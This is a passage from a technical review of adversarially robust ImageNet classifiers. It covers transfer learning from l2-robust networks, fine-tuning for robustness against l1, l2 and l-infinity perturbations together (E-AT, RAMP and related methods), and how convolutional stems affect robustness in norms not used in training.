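Salman and colleagues built their collection to study transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another task. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, which suggests that robust networks should transfer worse because their clean accuracy is lower. But other work had found that robust networks learn features closer to those people use. For example, an image can be roughly reconstructed from a robust network's internal features, but not from an ordinary network's.

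Salman and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on 12 image datasets in two ways. In the fixed-feature setting, they froze the network and trained only a new final layer. In the full-network setting, they trained all the weights. For each dataset, they compared the accuracy of the best ordinary network and the best l2 network on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Fixed features: ordinary | Fixed features: l2 | Full network: ordinary | Full network: l2 |
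|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With fixed features, the l2 networks were ahead on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 points, though the lead was less than 0.3 points on three of them. With full training, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and the l2 networks were slightly behind on two datasets. Choosing among several radii biases the comparison in favor of the l2 networks, but Salman and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing the radius with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. The best l2 networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

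The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that a network trained at a large radius learns to ignore the fine detail needed to tell similar birds or aircraft apart. CIFAR images lack such detail because they are small images enlarged to ImageNet size. To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best radii were then similar to those for CIFAR, which they regard as support for the idea but not proof.

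The networks that transfer best are often not very robust. When Salman and colleagues fixed the radius at 3 and fully retrained a DenseNet-161, a convolutional network with many cross-connections, it did better than an ordinary DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worse on the other five datasets. On Pets, it scored 91.9% and the ordinary network scored 94.6%. Among networks with the same radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy again transferred better. The l2 networks also continued to improve as they became wider, while ordinary networks stopped improving or got worse.

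Training against l-infinity changes also improves transfer learning. When Salman and colleagues transferred ResNet-50s with fixed features, one trained against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 scored 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.2% and 55.6% for an ordinary one. Transfer learning is therefore a reason to use adversarial training, but these results give little reason to prefer one norm to the other.

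### Comparing what robust networks learn

Researchers also used the collection to study learned features, because it has many architectures trained in the same way at the same radii. One question is whether different networks learn the same features, which would let a researcher who understood one network understand the rest. In a 2022 study, Jones and colleagues had argued that robust ImageNet networks come close to doing so.

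Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim on seven convolutional networks trained against l2 changes. They took most of the weights from Salman and colleagues' collection and trained the missing networks with the same recipe. For each pair of networks trained at the same radius, they compared the final predictions and used four similarity measures to compare the features just before the final layer.

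As the radius grew from 0 to 3, the networks' features became more similar by all four measures, but the networks agreed less often on the class of ordinary photographs. Lower accuracy could explain part of this drop, since networks that make more errors have more ways to disagree. However, Klabunde and colleagues calculated that much higher agreement was still possible at the accuracies they observed.

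They found the likely cause in the final layer, which turns features into classes. When they replaced this layer in the networks trained at radius 3 and trained the new one for 30 epochs, most pairs of networks agreed more often than before, and more often than pairs of ordinary networks. With the new layers, the networks had lower clean accuracy and lost some of their robustness.

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the networks on images altered to contain only what one network relies on. They started from a photograph of a different class and changed it until that network's internal features nearly matched those for the target photograph. On these images, agreement between the networks rose with the training radius, so robust networks seem to use more of the same visual cues. On ordinary photographs, the similarity of features did not rise consistently with the radius for networks trained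 on 100 ImageNet classes or on CIFAR-10.

Some of the added networks may have trained badly. A DenseNet-161 trained at radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 60.1%, while the same design trained at radius 3 had 66.1%. In the original collection, clean accuracy falls steadily as the radius increases over this range. This makes the results at intermediate radii less certain but does not affect the comparison between ordinary networks and those trained at radius 3.

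All seven architectures date from 2017 or earlier. The largest, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, has 223 million parameters, more than twice as many as Swin-B. Its clean accuracy is 69.7% when trained at radius 3. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts lead the l-infinity ranking, but neither Salman and colleagues nor Klabunde and colleagues trained one against l2 changes. Croce and Hein produced l2-robust transformers by fine-tuning l-infinity networks instead of training from scratch.

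## One epoch of fine-tuning for l1, l2 and all three norms

Training an ImageNet network against l-infinity changes gives it little or no robustness to l1 changes, and training one from scratch against all three norms would take even more compute. Croce and Hein instead fine-tuned networks that others had already trained against one norm, continuing the training from the existing weights. A single epoch made the networks moderately robust to l-infinity, l2 and l1 changes together. To their knowledge, nobody had reported such a network for ImageNet before.

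Networks from the l-infinity leaderboard still have this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models in several norms and finds that worst-case accuracy averages 23.5 points below l-infinity accuracy. It also profiles some networks norm by norm, and l1 attacks do the most damage to those with l-infinity training.

### Training against several norms at once

To train against three norms, the inner maximum of the training objective must cover the worst change in any of the three balls. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. The MAX method runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss:

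$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The AVG method runs the same three attacks but trains on all three results, so it doesn't discard any of them when their losses are nearly equal. Both methods take about three times as long as training against one norm.

Maini and colleagues combined the three norms in a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each attack step, MSD computes one gradient, uses it to try an l-infinity, an l2 and an l1 step, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This needs three forward passes per step but only one backward pass, so MSD takes about twice as long as training against one norm. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch and runs only that attack, so it takes almost no longer than single-norm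 training.

Croce and Hein compared these methods with their own, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-18, 10 attack steps, and radii of 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. The fine-tuning runs started from an l-infinity network with a union accuracy of 7.7%.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy, trained from scratch | Union accuracy, three epochs of fine-tuning |
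|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 151 | 6.3% | – |
| SAT | 161 | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| AVG | 479 | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| MAX | 466 | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| MSD | 306 | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.4% | 42.2% |

MAX and MSD work best when training from scratch, and E-AT comes within 2 points of them in a third to a half of the time. With fine-tuning, the three perform almost equally well. AVG takes the longest but has the lowest union accuracy, probably because the average loss can improve while the network remains weak in one norm.

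### Extreme norm adversarial training

E-AT leaves out l2 attacks entirely. For each batch, it runs either an l1 or an l-infinity attack, and it chooses between them according to how badly the network currently does under each:

$$P(p) = \frac{\mathrm{rerr}_p}{\mathrm{rerr}_1 + \mathrm{rerr}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

Here rerr is the robust error, the share of attacked training images that the network gets wrong. The trainer keeps a running average of it from the batches on which each attack has already run, so choosing which attack to use requires no extra attacks. A network with 30% accuracy under l-infinity attack and none under l1 attack would initially train on l1 attacks in about 59% of its batches. That percentage then falls as the network improves against l1.

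This adaptive choice matters less than the decision to leave out l2. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein compared it with choosing the two norms equally often. The adaptive choice raised union accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points for networks that had started with l2 or l1 training, about as much as the results varied between random seeds. It made no difference for networks that had started with l-infinity training.

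### Why two norms may be enough

The argument for leaving out l2 attacks is based on linear classifiers, which compute a score w·x + b and use its sign to choose between two classes. Suppose a correctly classified image has a score of m > 0. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the worst l-infinity change lowers the score by ε∞‖w‖₁ and the worst l1 change lowers it by ε₁‖w‖∞. If the classifier withstands both attacks, m is larger than either amount.

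The worst l2 change of length r lowers the score by r‖w‖₂. The square of ‖w‖₂ is the sum of the squared weights, which is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of all absolute weights. It follows that

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}\;\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty \cdot \epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1} \;\le\; \max\big(\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\; \epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big) \;<\; m$$

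The classifier therefore withstands every l2 change of length up to √(ε₁ε∞). With Croce and Hein's ImageNet radii of 255 for l1 and 4/255 for l-infinity, this length is 2.

The same argument has a geometric form. The convex hull of the two balls contains every change in either ball and every weighted average of such changes. A linear classifier's score for an average of two changes is the average of their scores, so if neither change flips the decision, their average cannot flip it either. Robustness to the two balls therefore extends to the whole hull. In earlier work, Croce and Hein had derived the exact radius of the largest l2 ball that fits inside:

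$$r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. On ImageNet the ratio is 16,256.25, so α is 0.25 and the radius is 2.00001.

The two balls without their averages cover much less. The shortest change outside both balls moves one value slightly more than 4/255 and spreads the rest of the l1 budget evenly over the other 150,527 values. Its length is about

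$$r_{\text{union}} \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{\epsilon_1^2}{d-1}} = \sqrt{0.0002 + 0.4320} \approx 0.66$$

where d is the number of values in the image. Without the hull argument, robustness to l1 and l-infinity changes would guarantee only a third of the l2 radius that Croce and Hein test.

They recommend E-AT only when the l2 ball inside the hull is larger than the l2 threat model. On ImageNet the two are almost exactly the same size, which is partly why they chose an l2 radius of 2. This near-equality depends on their large l1 radius. With the radius of 75 that Singh and colleagues use, the hull would contain an l2 ball of radius only about 1.1, so the argument would not cover an l2 radius of 2.

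For deep networks, the argument is a conjecture. A network with ReLU activations is linear only within regions of the input space, and an allowed change can move the input from one region to another. Even if the network is robust to two changes, their average may move the input into a region where the network behaves differently.

Croce and Hein tested the conjecture on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with several pairs of radii. They kept the product of the two radii constant, so the l2 ball inside the hull always had a radius of about 0.62, while the radius of the one inside the union alone ranged from 0.13 (for radii of 16/255 and 6) to 0.44 (for 4/255 and 24). The networks' accuracy fell in much the same way as the l2 attack grew, whereas their l2 robustness should have differed greatly if only the union mattered. Croce and Hein link the small differences to clean accuracy.

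They also recorded which norm produced the highest loss during MAX training. It was usually l-infinity; l1 did so three to four times less often, and l2 almost never did. The l2 attack therefore added computation but had little effect on the training.

Their ImageNet results fit the conjecture too. After E-AT fine-tuning, the small vision transformer XCiT-S had 51.3% accuracy under l2 attack, compared with 51.4% after fine-tuning directly against l2 changes. For DeiT-S, another small transformer, both figures were 46.1%. For a ResNet-50 with l-infinity training, they were 41.1% and 41.5%, respectively. These comparisons cover a single l2 radius, so they are a narrower test than the CIFAR-10 one.

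E-AT does worse when the l2 threat model extends beyond the hull. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised the l2 radius on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 and kept the other two radii at their usual values. A network trained from scratch with E-AT then had 25.5% accuracy under l2 attack, compared with 35.7% for MAX, which includes l2 attacks in training.

### Results on ImageNet

Croce and Hein fine-tuned five ImageNet networks with E-AT for one epoch each, using 5 attack steps for l-infinity and 15 for l1. If half the batches use each norm, this takes about 11 forward-backward passes per image, compared with 360 for each of Salman and colleagues' 90-epoch training runs. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, except for the last column, which gives union accuracy before it.

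| Starting network | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 255 | Union | Union before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l-infinity, from the 2019 library | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity, from another group | 60.1% | 29.2% | 42.1% | 24.5% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, l-infinity | 62.6% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 24.8% | 23.6% | 3.1% |
| XCiT-S, l-infinity | 68.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
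| ResNet-50, l2, from the 2019 library | 56.7% | 26.7% | 41.0% | 25.4% | 23.1% | 13.5% |

XCiT-S gave the best result. Its l1 accuracy rose from 2.7% to 28.4% and its l2 accuracy from 45.3% to 51.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0% and its l-infinity accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4%.

Union accuracy here depends largely on the l1 attack. XCiT-S correctly classified 28.4% of test images under the l1 attack and 26.7% under each of the three attacks, so only 1.7% of images passed l1 but failed in another norm. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity was the hardest norm, and networks trained for l-infinity were the best starting points. On ImageNet, the best starting point among the ResNet-50s was the l2 network, which already had some l1 robustness, but it led the second l-infinity network by only half a point.

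Better l-infinity training gave only a small advantage after fine-tuning. The second l-infinity ResNet-50 led the library's model under l-infinity attack by 7 points before fine-tuning but only 2 points after, and its union accuracy was only 1 point higher. It also lost 8 points of clean accuracy, the most of any network in the table.

Longer fine-tuning helps slightly. When Croce and Hein trained the l2 ResNet-50 for three epochs instead of one, every measure improved by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and union accuracy rose from 23.1% to 23.7%.

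The short fine-tuning works because the network is already robust to one kind of change. On CIFAR-10, three epochs of E-AT starting from an ordinary ResNet-18 gave a union accuracy of 29.8%, compared with 41.2% when starting from an l-infinity network. The ordinary network's clean accuracy also dropped from 94.4% to 66.6%. Even 15 epochs from the ordinary network gave lower clean and union accuracy than three epochs from the robust one. E-AT therefore reuses the original adversarial training but still requires it.

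Training against several norms also gave some protection against attacks that are not defined by a norm. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks, trained from scratch, against eight such attacks, including altered patches, frames around the image, fog and snow. The network trained with E-AT classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained against one norm. They did not repeat this test on ImageNet.

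### Fine-tuning for one new norm

One epoch of fine-tuning can also switch a network's robustness from one norm to another. In these runs, Croce and Hein used only attacks in the new norm, at the same radii as before.

| Starting network | Fine-tuned against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, l-infinity | l2 | 71.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% | 9.5% |
| XCiT-S, l-infinity | l1 | 65.8% | 25.2% | 47.1% | 33.9% |
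| DeiT-S, l-infinity | l2 | 66.5% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 9.6% |
| DeiT-S, l-infinity | l1 | 61.0% | 23.9% | 42.9% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | l2 | 62.9% | 25.5% | 41.5% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity | l1 | 57.7% | 18.0% | 37.6% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50, l2 | l-infinity | 59.1% | 31.5% | 40.1% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50, l2 | l1 | 56.8% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 28.7% |

With l1 fine-tuning, XCiT-S reached 33.9% accuracy under l1 attack, 5.5 points more than with E-AT. But its l-infinity accuracy fell from 41.7% to 25.2%, and union accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy in any one norm. E-AT has a union accuracy of 26.7%, so it is the better choice when the attacker may use any of the three norms.

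Models lose much less accuracy when switched between l-infinity and l2. After one epoch of fine-tuning against l-infinity changes, the library's l2 ResNet-50 had 31.5% accuracy under l-infinity attack, compared with 29.8% for the library's l-infinity model, though the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy was 3.8 points lower. After one epoch against l2 changes, the l-infinity model reached 41.5% under l2 attack and kept its clean accuracy of 62.9%. The library's l2 model had 40.5% under l2 attack and 58.7% on clean images, but its training radius was 3 instead of 2, which puts it at a disadvantage on clean images.

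One epoch of fine-tuning can therefore turn an l-infinity network into a comparable l2 network. One epoch also gives substantial robustness for l1, but that epoch takes much longer.

### The extra cost of l1

On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning took Croce and Hein about 6 hours for l-infinity or l2, 20 hours for l1, and 13.5 hours for E-AT. The l1 attack used 15 steps instead of 5, so by the K+1 rule l1 training should need 2.7 times as much computation as l-infinity training, but it took 3.3 times as long. The more complicated l1 step and projection may account for part of the difference.

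The E-AT figure is what one would expect if about 54% of the batches used l1 attacks. The sampling rule would give l1 a similar share, 53%, because the fine-tuned XCiT-S has error rates of 71.6% under l1 attack and 63.6% under l-infinity attack.

The claim that E-AT takes no longer than single-norm training therefore needs a qualification on ImageNet, where it took more than twice as long as l-infinity training because about half of its batches used the slower l1 attack. Based on the times for each norm, MAX would need about 30 hours per epoch and SAT about 11. Croce and Hein left MAX, AVG and MSD out of their ImageNet experiments because they required too much computation, but they tested SAT. Its union accuracy was 19.4% when fine-tuned from the library's l-infinity ResNet-50 and 21.1% from the l2 one, about 2 points below E-AT in both cases. SAT uses l1 attacks in only a third of its batches,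 so part of E-AT's advantage may come from using more compute on the hardest norm.

An l1 attack needs more steps because each step changes only a few pixel values, and it may take many steps to find the most harmful combination.

The projection can also undo some of this progress. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give a formula for the exact projection when each pixel value also has its own limit. Without that extra limit, it becomes

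$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\, 0),\; -x_i,\; 1 - x_i\big)$$

Here v is the change before projection, z the change after it, and x the original image. If the change exceeds the l1 budget, the program searches for the λ that brings it back to the budget. It subtracts λ from the size of every entry, so any entry smaller than λ returns to zero. One projection can therefore completely undo the change to a pixel value that the attack has only begun to alter.

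Shirian and colleagues used their version to test how much l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with an l1 radius of 20, far below the 255 that Croce and Hein use, another sign that researchers have not agreed on a radius. The attack succeeded on 89.0% of the images the network classified correctly. When no value could change by more than 4/255, it still succeeded on 85.0%. These capped changes all lie inside the standard l-infinity ball, so an l1 attacker doesn't need concentrated changes to fool an ordinary network. Concentrated changes probably matter more against a network with l-infinity training, which is trained to withstand small changes spread over many values. Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks varied more in how much the cap weakened the attack.

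They also found that the limits must apply throughout the attack. In some settings, projecting after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than clipping the change only at the end.

### RAMP

Jiang and Singh noticed that a network with l-infinity training loses much of its l-infinity robustness within one epoch of l1 training or E-AT. RAMP, their training method, tries to preserve it. For each batch, it runs both an l-infinity and an l1 attack and uses the loss

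$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in \gamma} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x_i)\,\|\,p_1(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the larger of the losses on the two altered images, as in MAX. The second covers only the set γ of images that the network still classifies correctly under l-infinity attack, and n_c is the size of γ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. This term pulls the predictions under l1 attack towards the correct ones under l-infinity attack. Like adversarial logit pairing, it penalises differences between predictions for two versions of an image, but here an attack has altered both versions.

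When training from scratch, Jiang and Singh also mix in updates from ordinary training to preserve clean accuracy. They run one epoch of ordinary training and one of adversarial training from the same weights, then compare the two updates layer by layer. They keep the ordinary update only in layers where it points in a similar direction to the adversarial one.

On ImageNet, they fine-tuned for one epoch with Croce and Hein's radii of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. They also reran E-AT for comparison.

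| Network and method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, E-AT, Croce and Hein | 68.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |
| XCiT-S, E-AT, rerun | 68.4% | 38.1% | 51.8% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| XCiT-S, RAMP | 66.0% | 35.7% | 50.2% | 30.0% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50, E-AT, Croce and Hein | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-50, E-AT, rerun | 58.2% | 26.9% | 39.5% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
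| ResNet-50, RAMP | 55.6% | 25.1% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 20.9% |

RAMP's union accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of the E-AT rerun for XCiT-S and 3.1 points higher for ResNet-50. Against the original E-AT results, it was only 2.4 points higher for XCiT-S and was 0.8 points lower for ResNet-50. Jiang and Singh tested with the full AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein used only two of its attacks. The stricter test does not explain the gap between the rerun and the original results well, because it should have lowered accuracy in every norm, and the rerun of XCiT-S scored lower only under l1 attack and higher under l-infinity and l2.

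The learning rate is a more likely cause. Jiang and Singh list initial rates of 0.005 for ResNet-50 and 0.0001 for XCiT-S, which are half and one fifth of the rates Croce and Hein used. If Jiang and Singh also used these lower rates for the rerun, one epoch would have changed the l-infinity-trained networks less and left them with less l1 robustness.

RAMP also takes more compute per epoch because it runs both attacks on every batch. By the K+1 rule, it needs about 21 passes per image, nearly twice as many as E-AT. Its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than E-AT's on both networks. RAMP has the best union accuracy of these ImageNet results, but its advantage over a well-tuned E-AT run with the same compute is probably small.

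### Generalist++ and Robust CurveMoE

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of a network. One copy trains against l-infinity changes, another against l2 changes, and in one version a third trains on clean images. The method keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically resets every copy to that average. The final network is this average, so it is no larger than a single copy.

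The ImageNet experiments used an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l2 radius of 64/255, with three attack steps in training and no l1 attacks. A ResNet-50 trained with the version that uses two adversarial copies had 64.9% clean accuracy, 35.9% under l-infinity attack and 59.0% under l2 attack, compared with 64.0%, 35.0% and 57.3% for a ResNet-50 with standard l-infinity training. The gain in l2 accuracy is small partly because the l2 radius is an eighth of the one Croce and Hein use, and l-infinity training alone already gives most of the robustness at that radius.

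The "union" score of 47.4% that Wang, Mo and colleagues report for this network is the average of its l-infinity and l2 accuracies. Its actual union accuracy, the share of images that withstand both attacks, cannot exceed 35.9%. On ImageNet, they compared their method only with standard and fast adversarial training, so the results do not show whether it is better than E-AT or RAMP at that scale.

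They did run E-AT on CIFAR-10, where their ResNet-18 reached 72.7% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack. Croce and Hein had reported 81.9% and 43.0% with a similar network and the same l-infinity radius. As with Jiang and Singh's rerun, the new method's advantage depends heavily on how well its developers trained the baseline.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network that sends each image to specialised parts of itself. The experts come from points along a curve between trained networks in the space of possible weights. The method reached a union accuracy of 39.7% over l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8% for MSD. ImageNet-100 has only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so this score is not comparable with RAMP's 29.1% on the full dataset.

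## Architecture changes and robustness to norms not used in training

Fine-tuning for several norms is slow mainly because l1 attacks need many steps. But some networks trained only against l-infinity attacks already resist l2 and l1 attacks much better than others, so a good architecture might provide part of this robustness without such fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues investigated this on ImageNet by training networks only against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, then running AutoAttack in all three norms, with radii of 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. In several networks, a small change to the first layers hardly affected l-infinity accuracy but raised l2 and l1 accuracy by about 10 points.

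The l1 scores here are for a radius of 75, so they are not comparable with those for fine-tuning, where Croce and Hein used a radius of 255. XCiT-S with l-infinity training scores 22.7% at a radius of 75 but only 2.7% at 255.

### Patch stems and convolutional stems

The stem is the first part of a network and shrinks the image to a coarser grid of features. The patch stem of a vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square, in a single step, into a list of numbers called a token. The rest of the network is a series of identical blocks, each of which can combine information from all the tokens. ConvNeXt also starts with separate patches, but they measure only 4 by 4 pixels, and later stages shrink the grid further. Singh and colleagues also tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the large patches and identical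 blocks of a ViT but processes the patches with convolutions.

In a patch stem, each pixel feeds into only one cell of the grid. A convolutional stem shrinks the image more gradually, with overlapping filters. For the ViT and Isotropic ConvNeXt, Singh and colleagues adopted an existing design with four convolutional layers. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so every layer halves the width of the grid, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. For ConvNeXt, which needs a grid 56 cells wide, they designed a stem with two such layers. Each cell of that grid depends on a 7 by 7 pixel area, and neighbouring areas overlap because they start four pixels apart.

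The new stem needs little extra computation. A forward pass takes 2.9% more computation in ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt used, and 8.1% more in ViT-S, a small ViT. The number of parameters grows by 0.1% in ConvNeXt-T and 3.3% in ViT-S.

### The training recipe

Singh and colleagues began adversarial training with networks that already classified clean ImageNet images well. They could download suitable weights for networks with patch stems. For networks with convolutional stems, they loaded the same weights into everything but the stem, gave the stem random weights, and ran ordinary training for 50 or 100 epochs. This brought clean accuracy to within about one percentage point of the patch version.

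The good starting point allowed Singh and colleagues to use heavy augmentation, or strong random edits to the training images. These edits distort images, blend pairs of them, paste part of one into another and erase random rectangles. Other groups had found that such edits could make adversarial training collapse, especially in small networks. Training also failed for Singh and colleagues when they used heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights.

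They attacked each batch with two steps of the automatic PGD from AutoAttack. Most runs lasted 50 epochs and the longest lasted 300. By the K+1 rule, that is 150 to 900 forward-backward passes per image, not counting the ordinary training beforehand. Salman and colleagues used 360 passes per image for their l2 networks. The whole study used about 20,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours.

### Separating the stem from the recipe

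The table shows accuracy as Singh and colleagues added the parts of the recipe one at a time. In each cell, the first figure is for the patch stem and the second for the convolutional stem.

| Network and training | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, random start, 50 epochs | 37.1% → 37.6% | 28.9% → 40.2% | 8.8% → 18.6% |
| with a normally trained start | 41.6% → 42.2% | 42.4% → 42.4% | 18.9% → 19.7% |
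| and heavy augmentation | 46.5% → 47.5% | 38.1% → 47.8% | 14.9% → 24.6% |
| and 300 epochs | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |
| ViT-S, random start, 50 epochs | 31.8% → 34.4% | 35.5% → 39.2% | 15.1% → 20.4% |
| with a normally trained start | 39.1% → 44.3% | 34.5% → 47.1% | 12.6% → 23.2% |
| and heavy augmentation | 39.2% → 44.0% | 37.3% → 47.1% | 16.2% → 25.9% |
| and 300 epochs | 44.0% → 48.1% | 37.5% → 50.4% | 15.1% → 26.7% |

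When ConvNeXt-T starts from random weights, the new stem adds only half a point of l-infinity accuracy, which is within the sampling error, but it adds 11 points of l2 accuracy and more than doubles l1 accuracy. A researcher who tested only l-infinity would have seen little reason to change the stem. The effect is even larger on Isotropic ConvNeXt, where l2 accuracy rises from 20.8% to 40.0% and l1 accuracy from 4.0% to 23.8%.

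Starting adversarial training from a normally trained model can also produce these gains. It gives ConvNeXt-T the same l2 accuracy with either stem. Heavy augmentation reopens the gap, raising the patch-stem version's l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowering its l2 accuracy by 4.3 and its l1 accuracy by 4.0. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation improves all three. The convolutional stem therefore matters most for ConvNeXt-T because it lets the benefits of augmentation extend to the other norms. For ViT-S, starting from a normally trained model itself widens the gap between the stems.

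The advantage also shrinks in larger networks. After 50 epochs with the full recipe, the new stem adds 9.7 points of l2 accuracy to ConvNeXt-T, 7.0 to the medium-sized ConvNeXt-S and only 1.5 to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. The similarly sized ViT-B gains 2.2 points in l2 but loses 1.9 in l1. The large gains in small networks are therefore a poor guide to the stem's effect on the top-ranked models.

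Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse change on InternImage, a recent convolutional network that already has a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left l-infinity accuracy at 47.0% and lowered l2 accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. Both differences favor the convolutional stem but are only about twice the sampling error.

Singh and colleagues compared several stems for ConvNeXt and chose one partly for its l2 and l1 scores. The l2 and l1 tests were therefore not entirely independent of the choice of architecture, although training did not use those norms. This selection probably explains little of the gain in robustness, because ViT-S improves about as much with a stem taken from earlier work.

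The l2 results are comparable to those of fine-tuning against several norms. ViT-S with the new stem reaches 50.4% under l2 attack and 48.1% under l-infinity attack after 300 epochs. XCiT-S, which Croce and Hein fine-tuned with E-AT, reached 51.3% and 36.4%, respectively, at the same radii. The l1 results are weaker and limit union accuracy, which is at most 26.7% for ViT-S even at the small l1 radius.

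### ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B

Singh and colleagues trained the two large architectures with convolutional stems for 50 and 250 epochs, using two attack steps.

| Network | Epochs | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 75.3% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 50 | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

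After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.5 points in l-infinity, so it would rank higher on RobustBench, but ViT-B leads by 7.2 points in l2 and 8.7 in l1. Longer training improved both networks in l-infinity. It also widened ViT-B's lead in the other two norms, where ViT-B gained one or two points and ConvNeXt-B lost about one in each.

Older models show an even sharper contrast. RobArch-L, a convolutional network with 104 million parameters, has 48.9% l-infinity accuracy, 12 points more than a 22-million-parameter ViT-S from another group. But the ViT-S is more accurate in l2 (41.4% to 39.5%) and l1 (21.8% to 14.7%). A model's l-infinity ranking therefore does not reliably predict its ranking in the other norms, particularly across different architectures.

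### Possible explanations for the stem's effect

Singh and colleagues say it is an open question why the convolutional stem helps so much against l2 and l1 attacks. Earlier findings on stems conflict. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports that convolutional stems make transformers more robust, and credits the stems' ability to capture low-level features such as edges and corners. Its main evidence comes from FGSM, a weak attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers become less robust when modules for learning local structure precede the transformer blocks.

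A patch stem can also improve l2 robustness. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt and gave each version 16 epochs of l-infinity training. The original ResNet stem is a 7 by 7 convolution followed by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Replacing it with a patch stem barely changed l-infinity accuracy, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but raised l2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%.

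Croce and Hein conjectured that separate patches make the two threat models more alike. For a change δ to d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

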